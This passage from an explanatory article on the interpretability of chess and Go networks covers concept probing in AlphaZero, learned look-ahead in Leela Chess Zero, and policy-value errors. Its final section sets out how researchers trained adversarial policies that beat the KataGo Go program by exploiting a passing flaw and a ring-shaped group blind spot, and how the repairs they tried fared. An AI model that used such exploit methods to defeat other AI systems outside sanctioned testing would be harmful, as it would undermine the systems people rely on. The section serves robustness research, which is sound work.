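To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of who is winning, the researchers reversed the procedure and tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the number for one concept. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and +1, the same range as the value. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each saved version of the network and tracked how the weights changed.

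"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first fits a linear model that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps, the model's weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. AlphaZero's training loss has no term for piece values, but a side with an extra rook usually wins, so a network that learns to predict results also learns roughly what a rook is worth.

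The researchers then used six broader concepts from Stockfish as predictors, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. Material was the main predictor early in training. King safety, mobility and threats did not gain substantial weight until about 32,000 steps. Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which covers particular combinations of pieces, had almost no weight at any stage. The preprint and the published paper differ on space, which is how much of the board a side controls. In the preprint, space emerges late and has a low weight. In the published version, which averages three training runs, McGrath and colleagues detected an effect of both space and material after only 2,000 steps.

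Kramnik watched games and reached a similar conclusion about the order in which AlphaZero learned chess concepts. The team had versions of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps play each other, and Kramnik commented on the games before seeing any of the other results.

- The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games. Kramnik thought that the earlier version had only a crude sense of material and lost pieces in exchanges.
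- The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once. It understood king safety better, and its opponent underestimated its attacks and its long-term sacrifices.
- The 128,000-step version won 52 games against the 64,000-step version and lost 8. It could better judge which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material.

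AlphaZero learned what pieces are worth before it learned when something else on the board matters more, so its sacrifices don't come from a failure to learn piece values.

Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned sharp tactics before quiet, positional play. To test this, the team had successive versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next stage it gained 152 and 123. The larger tactical gains fit Kramnik's suspicion, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues treat them as circumstantial evidence.

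### Openings in human history and in separate training runs

At the start of training, AlphaZero's policy gave White's 20 possible first moves about the same probability, and it then narrowed its choices. By contrast, nearly all of the 135 human games from before 1800 in the researchers' database began with the king's pawn moving two squares, and other first moves became common only later.

McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits of entropy. An even choice among 20 moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, AlphaZero averaged 2.86 bits, which is like choosing evenly among about seven moves. The earliest human games had 0.33 bits, equivalent to little more than one option. Top-level games at the end of the twentieth century had 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four options.

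The comparison is imperfect because the human records come mostly from fairly skilled players, while AlphaZero's training includes its own beginner games. AlphaZero's self-play also includes deliberate randomness, which keeps some probability on weaker moves. Still, people could evidently have discovered openings in a different order.

AlphaZero learned its openings suddenly. Its choices stayed close to random for about 25,000 steps, then it fully adopted the king's pawn move within roughly 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. The four most popular human replies to that move went from 20% of the policy's probability to 80% by about 60,000 steps. This happened just after the network had learned the basic value of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it could recognise a good opening only once it had some idea of what makes a good position.

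Even with the same objective, separate runs could end up with different habits. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings in chess. These are the probabilities that the four finished policies gave to Black's two main replies:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Defence (knight to f6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
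| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Many experts now consider the two replies equally good, but the policy in each run strongly preferred one rather than dividing its probability between them. The Berlin Defence was the favourite opening of the AlphaZero that DeepMind described in 2018, but another run might well have preferred something else. When two moves lead to equally good results, the training objective favours neither, so chance events in training can determine which one the policy prefers. The underlying concepts varied much less between runs than the preferred reply did.

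### Why a probe can't show what the network uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses this information to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations. Their predictions of the value output are also correlational.

The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose the network represents only whether a king has castled. Castled kings are usually safer, so a probe for king safety would score well, even on new positions from the same kind of games.

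Researchers normally separate a cause from something that accompanies it by changing one thing and watching the effect. This is hard in chess because changing one concept often changes another. For example, if a queen shields its king from an enemy rook and an experimenter moves the queen out of danger, the king is now in check, so two concepts have changed. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in real play, where its output may mean little.

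Probes also find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for, so McGrath and colleagues also tried breaking the activations into recurring patterns without a list of concepts. This produced 720 patterns. One corresponded to the diagonal moves available to a player, and another to the number of enemy pieces that could reach each square, but the researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

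### Searching for concepts that people don't have

Five members of the team and Lisa Schut of the University of Oxford later tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not, and then to teach those concepts to grandmasters (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such a disagreement suggests that the stronger version had learned something late in training.

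In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that the concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one. They looked for the simplest such list:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t steps of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t steps of the rejected line. The dot product v·z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes most of the weights zero.

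An invented example with three activations shows the idea:

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Only activation 2 is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the weights (0, 1, 0) meet the conditions. The weights (0, 0, 0) also meet the conditions as written, so a working version has to rule them out, for instance by requiring a minimum difference. The real problem has thousands of activations and compares the preferred line with several rejected ones. It is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can reliably find the best answer without getting stuck on a merely good one. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

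The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of themed strategy puzzles, the conditions held in 92% of new cases. When they pushed the network's activations in the direction of a theme's weights, the network found the right move in that theme's puzzles more often. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that the direction affects the choice of moves. But the test used human themes, and the new concepts might not have the same effect.

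Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching because they were already familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages.

The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much any extra training would help. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

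The second test checked whether each concept was novel. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, ran both sets through the network, and tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from the patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better. That removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

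A concept can pass this test without being new to people. The comparison covers only what grandmasters have played, as AlphaZero's network represents it, and players may know ideas they rarely get to use. In the PNAS version of their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any new idea resembles an old one once put into words.

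### A queen retreat that most players would miss

In one position from the study, White is to play on move 37, with queen and rooks aimed at a weakly defended black king. Most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. The grandmaster who studied the position chose that move, expecting it to lead to equality.

AlphaZero retreated its queen to c1, on White's back row. Schut and colleagues explain that White cannot break through on the king's side and can keep an advantage only by moving its pieces to the other side of the board. People reject the retreat partly because it gives Black time to organise a defence.

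In AlphaZero's main line, White captures nothing for six moves. One rook goes to e1 and the other to c2, in front of the queen, and a bishop moves to a4, where it attacks a pawn on c6. White's pawns then drive away a black rook and then the black queen. On the seventh move the bishop takes the c6 pawn, and Black's queen takes the bishop. White's knight then moves out of the way of the rook on c2, so that the rook attacks the queen and the knight attacks Black's rook.

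Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero changes plans more readily than people do. A person who has spent many moves building an attack expects to finish it, but AlphaZero's search re-evaluates the position each turn, and its objective doesn't reward completing an earlier plan.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters in the study were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the published scores are anonymous:

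| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

Together, they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Schut and colleagues report that scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

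The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Only four players took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less likely to do this. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, similar to the comparison made for the student networks, would have helped to test this.

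In their comments, the players described some ideas as "something new" and "not natural", and could often explain afterwards why AlphaZero's move worked. In the second round, they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. One concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. The grandmaster who studied it found the right move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because it seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn.

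In one case a grandmaster understood AlphaZero's move but still thought it was wrong. Playing Black in a drawn position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn and forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because Black could have kept playing without risk and given White chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero had learned against an opponent as strong as itself, and its objective scores every draw as 0. A human competitor would want the program to try for a win, but the designers had not specified that preference.

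### A chess network whose later layers look less human

A study of a different chess program suggests that the overlap with human concepts can shrink from one layer to the next. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examined a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, reads a position as a string of text, and plays at grandmaster level without search.

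The researchers probed it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their most accurate probe was an adaptation of Schut's method. In the early layers, the probes recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, which in some cases is little better than guessing.

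Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. The most accurate probe, trained on ordinary chess, was 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these positions, depending on the concept. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts, and that training for strong play makes a network's representations less like human ones.

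The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study compares early and late layers of one finished network, so it can't show whether the network became less human as it became stronger. McGrath and colleagues did follow a network through training, and most human concepts became easier to read as AlphaZero improved. One exception was Stockfish's measure of threats, which became easier to read and then harder. Across AlphaZero's layers, readability often levelled off towards the end, though it dropped sharply for a few concepts. The last layers choose a move, and by then separate information about, say, a knight outpost may no longer be useful.

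The two programs also learned differently. AlphaZero learned from games against itself and from the results of its own search, while the transformer's developers treated chess as sequence prediction. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on up to 100,000 positions per concept, but the puzzle collection Lomasov and colleagues used for ordinary chess has only 1,500 positions in total. With so few examples, a probe can easily miss information that is present, so a poor score on Chess960 may reflect a weakness in the probe as well as in the network.

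### How much of the knowledge people share

AlphaZero and human players share much basic knowledge that each learned independently. Both value a queen far above a pawn and take mobility and king safety into account, probably because these things affect who wins, so any person or program that learns to predict results tends to discover them. They overlap less in how much weight they give each factor in a given position, and this is where the grandmasters most often disagreed with AlphaZero.

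Nobody has explained most of what AlphaZero's later layers calculate, so it is harder to say how much it knows beyond this. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt on this problem from a forthcoming book by the reporter Grace Huckins. In it, Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics in Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He hopes that new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

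The excerpt presents the grandmaster study, which Been Kim of Google DeepMind co-wrote, as one attempt to pass a network's knowledge on to people. According to the excerpt, it is hard to judge how completely the players understood the concepts. They learned from examples, and no one had a full statement of the concepts to check their understanding against. Schut and colleagues describe the idea behind the queen retreat only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

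## Look-ahead learned by Leela Chess Zero's network

In AlphaZero's design, the network evaluates positions and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead. Researchers have asked whether a network trained this way also learns to look ahead without the search. They have mostly studied Leela Chess Zero, because its developers publish its networks and anyone can modify their internal computations.

The network in these studies takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. Its code does not include a search over possible moves. Its developers trained it on the same targets as AlphaZero (the share of search visits each move received and the game's final result), but the games and searches came from an earlier Leela network rather than from the network itself.

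The loss has no term for looking ahead, but it may reward looking ahead indirectly. The search that produced the training targets looked ahead, so a network that could anticipate a few moves would predict the search's choices better. A network could also predict many of those choices by recognizing patterns. For example, a knight that attacks the king and queen at once usually wins the queen, and a player can learn to spot that pattern without calculating any moves.

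### Swapping the activity on one square

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence of look-ahead in this network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since these probably don't need look-ahead, and those that the full network got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

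In one position, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turns separately, so the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should have some information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists at every layer. This let the researchers interfere with one square at a time, a technique called activation patching. They made a copy of the puzzle position with one small change, such as a missing pawn, choosing changes that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. Then they ran the full network on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's numbers at one layer with those from the changed position.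 If the winning move's probability fell sharply, that square must have held information the network needed.

The researchers measured the fall in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the winning move. Swapping the numbers for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most damaging other square in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

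The order in which squares become important inside the network is also consistent with look-ahead. The changed square matters most in the early layers, the third move's destination becomes important in the middle layers, and the first move's destination matters most in the last layers. A network that computed the third move (the rook move) and then used it to choose the first (the knight move) would show this order.

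### From the third move back to the first

Transformers carry information between squares with attention heads. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square takes from every other square. Leela's network has 360 heads, and Jenner and colleagues found that one of them, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the single weight that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

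Dozens of other heads each match the way one type of piece moves. A "rook head", for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between, so it could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's destination only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. In 60% of the puzzles in this test, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

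The team also trained a probe, like those that McGrath and colleagues used for chess concepts, to read a future move from the network's activity. Given the first move's destination, the probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. Unlike a probe, the experiments with swapped numbers and blocked heads can show that the network uses this information.

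This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical puzzles, but it provides little evidence about ordinary positions. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before the filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

### Longer lines and alternatives

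*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same techniques to longer puzzles, including about 2,200 that last seven moves, four of them the player's own. A probe still found the seventh move's destination more often than a probe on a random network did, though its accuracy was low. The fifth move's destination often affected the network's choice too, but how much depended on the type of position. The attention head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and more in puzzles that ended in checkmate than in others.

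Cruz also collected 609 positions with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Swapping the network's numbers for the destination square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore has information about both lines, but the result doesn't show that it compares them. The probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 100%, so lowering one good move's probability tends to raise the other's.

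Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching, but the two may not be very different. The attention head L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of destination squares whether it came in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Using a pattern that applies anywhere in a line to connect a move with its consequences is already part of calculation. However, neither study found a full search that compares many lines and picks the best, and whether such a search would amount to a goal is a separate question.

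### Reading the preferred move layer by layer

A network that looks ahead may still not play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) investigated this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* with the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. To read the network's preference after layer 9, for example, they set the later layers' contributions to zero and passed the result to the policy output as usual.

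They then had these shortened networks play one another. The ratings rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, but then climbed to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. (Layers are numbered 0 to 14.) In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) found a related effect in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Raising the rating made the network's moves depend more on deeper layers.

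The moves that Leela's network favours change a lot from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a check and layer 12 a rook move. The winning knight sacrifice became the clear favourite only at the end of the network.

In thousands of other puzzles, the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could continue correctly when given the position after the right first move and the opponent's reply. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed similar filters. The same thing happened in other Leela networks.

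### A checkmate that the last layers drop

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can take on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses. The table shows the probability of the winning move and of the two moves that the network rates highest in the end:

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
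| Layer 9 | 56.1% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The network ends up preferring to retreat the queen to c8, on Black's back row. Stockfish rates the resulting position as almost five pawns worse for Black.

The 45.7% after layer 0 is probably unrelated to look-ahead. The early layers give queen captures in general a high probability, and the next three moves on the list at that point were also queen captures. Look-ahead contributes later. When the researchers set the L12H12 weight between the third and first moves' destinations to zero, the final probability of taking on f1 fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

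The tests for look-ahead gave similar results across the forgotten puzzles. A probe could find the third move's destination in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved puzzles. To check how often the right answer depended on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles that showed signs of it and in which the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. After they removed the one L12H12 weight, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all of the head's other weights.

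The true share is probably higher, because information about future moves can take other routes through the network. But look-ahead has been shown to contribute to only a minority of these answers. In some of the others, a simple tendency to favor checks and captures may have led the network to rank the right move first.

### A learned preference for safe moves

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers apply a learned prior, in this case a preference for safe play, that is usually right in training positions.

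To test this, they used Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation to calculate how much each legal move would change a feature such as king safety, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability that a given layer assigned to the move. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 30% to a move that loses 10, the average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. By this measure, the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

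The researchers then worked out which change to the network's activations would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added that change at layer 13. The network then solved 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before, but missed 129 that it had solved. The same change recovered 71.7% of the large collection of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the change. Random changes helped much less.

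Besides recovering forgotten answers, steering let the network solve about a third of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. Steering seems to make the network play more boldly overall, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and forcing moves. The researchers found that favouring captures, checks and sacrifices explained only part of the effect. A preference for safety is the best explanation so far, but nobody has shown exactly how the network applies it.

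The last layer usually improves the network's play and raises its rating by about 600 points. Removing it to recover the solutions to the forgotten puzzles would therefore make Leela much weaker.

### What the training objective would have asked for

Leela's policy was trained to imitate a search, and that search generally favours the sacrifices the network rejects. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The training loss would therefore have pushed the network towards the solutions if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

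Leela's developers didn't explicitly train the network to look ahead or to be cautious. It apparently learned both because each helps to predict which move the search will choose. The two don't conflict in most positions, but in these puzzles the network plays the cautious move even though its look-ahead finds a checkmate two moves away. Someone who studied only its moves or only its look-ahead would therefore misjudge the other.

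The complete program usually finds the move because it adds a real search. It solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when the search could examine only 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 positions, and 99.1% with 2,048.

### When policy and value disagree

The search succeeds because the network's value output correctly rates most of these positions as wins once the first move has been played. In the example, the value output puts Black's chance of winning at 1.4% before the queen takes on f1 and 99.8% afterwards. The policy and value outputs are both wrong about the first position, so they don't contradict each other.

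In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that the policy and value outputs can contradict each other about the same position. They trained an open-source version of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four, which are simple enough for a computer to check the value against the correct result. In some tic-tac-toe positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value predicted a loss.

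AlphaZero's loss allows this because the policy and the value have separate targets, and no term compares one output with the other.

Suppose a player can win at once, and the policy gives the winning move a 95% probability while the value is −0.9. If the position comes up in training and the player wins, the update pushes the value up. If the position never comes up, both outputs depend on what the network learned from other positions, and the policy may generalize correctly while the value doesn't. Grupen and colleagues found the largest value errors in positions the program had seldom or never visited.

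The program still played tic-tac-toe perfectly, so its results did not reveal the problem. To find more errors in the larger games, the researchers made trained programs play their own lowest-rated moves, which led to positions neglected in training. They found more than 10,000 endgame positions with large value errors in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four.

Their overall score for disagreement is less reliable than these direct checks. To compute it, they convert the value v of the position after each move into a probability by dividing e^v by the sum of e^v over all moves. If one of five moves wins (+1) and the other four lose (−1), the winning move gets a probability of only 65%, even when the values are perfectly accurate. A policy that correctly gives that move 100% would then count as disagreeing with the values.

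The researchers reduced the errors by sometimes using the value to choose moves during training, and by adding rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions on which the value was inconsistent. These changes cut the average value error in the difficult positions by 55% in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four.

They didn't test chess, and in Leela the policy and value outputs mostly agree. For each forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues compared the value output's estimate for the position with the average of its estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy. The average chance of winning was 21.6% by the first method and 23.0% by the second, although the training loss doesn't require them to match.

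## Why the superhuman Go program KataGo lost to weak opponents

In Connect Four and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero-style training left large errors in the value output for positions that rarely or never came up in training. KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way, has similar errors, and they are serious enough that it can lose to an opponent most amateurs would beat.

David Wu published KataGo as open-source software in 2019, and volunteers have since donated computing time for its training. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play, and its network has a policy output and a value output. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the strength of the best network available when they ran their main experiments. With no search at all, it played like a weak professional. With more than 128 visits per move, it was better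 than any human. (One visit is one simulation of the search.)

### Groups, liberties and passing

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour next to each other along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*). A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. Players call a group alive if it is safe from capture, and dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

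A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Training an opponent for one purpose

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. They used KataGo's training method, except that the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. In these games, the attacker could only make ordinary moves, placing stones or passing.

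They also changed the attacker's search. In ordinary self-play, a program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would. When the attacker's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it instead used a move from KataGo's policy. The attacker could therefore find moves that work against KataGo even if a better player would punish them. This method doesn't require examining the parameters of KataGo's network, only running the network on chosen positions, which anyone can do with an open-source program.

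An untrained attacker would lose nearly every game against the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Once the attacker was winning often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually let KataGo search more deeply. Training the strongest attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

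### The first attack, which relied on passing

The first attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the rules in use, a player scores the empty points in an area only if the area contains no enemy stones. The scattered stones kept much of KataGo's territory from counting, so the attacker won with its corner.

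This attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. KataGo won only three games in a sample of 250. After its last move in these games, its value output gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning, and its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points.

Some Go players objected that KataGo's pass was reasonable because people play the same way. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Players following that convention would remove the scattered stones, and KataGo would probably win.

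Wang and colleagues reply that they had set KataGo to play under a standard computer ruleset instead of that convention. The ruleset, a slightly modified version of Tromp-Taylor, scores the board automatically. The network receives the ruleset as an input, and it had trained on this one at least as often as on any other. KataGo has optional features for human-style play, including one that encourages passing when the game seems over, but the researchers had turned these off.

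The reply is right about the rules, and KataGo did misjudge a game it had trained to play. But the objection still limits what the attack shows, because KataGo's mistake was about when to stop playing, in a position most people would count as won. The attack was also fragile and stopped working once KataGo used at least 32 search visits per move.

The researchers then blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had moves that might matter. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. (The patch also created a weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass.) They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different way to win, unrelated to scoring.

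### A ring of stones

The second attack depends on a cyclic group, a group whose stones form a closed ring. The attacker places a few stones that look dead, and KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, a loss large enough to decide the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo searched with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. On move 20, the attacker started building a small square of four stones. On move 74, it began to surround a ring of KataGo's stones, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

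KataGo's value output typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Wu has suggested that the network may count the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about its liberties along the group, from one part of its representation of the board to the next. In a ring, this information can return to where it started, and the network may count it again, so the group looks much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing one or two stones to break the ring without changing anything else important. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. The ring shape itself is therefore part of the problem, although this test can't show that the network counts liberties twice.

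### How much a deeper search helps

The attacker used 600 visits per move in these games. KataGo used many more, except in the first row:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are based on only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten points. But KataGo still lost most of its games with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

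More search helps KataGo in some positions but not in others. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

This is partly because the attacker had trained against deeper searches. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with about six against a shallower search. KataGo therefore had to search further ahead to detect the threat.

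### Other programs, and a win without a computer

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against what was then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server, a KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several more programs with the same attack.

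The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and when the public played against it on the Go server KGS, it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human who plays normally, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

### Three attempts at a repair

Starting in December 2022, Wu had KataGo begin 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of its games against the new network playing without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against networks trained this way, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits of search.

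Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after more training, along with two others. Each time, they trained new attackers against the repaired program. The table shows how often these won:

| Repaired program | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
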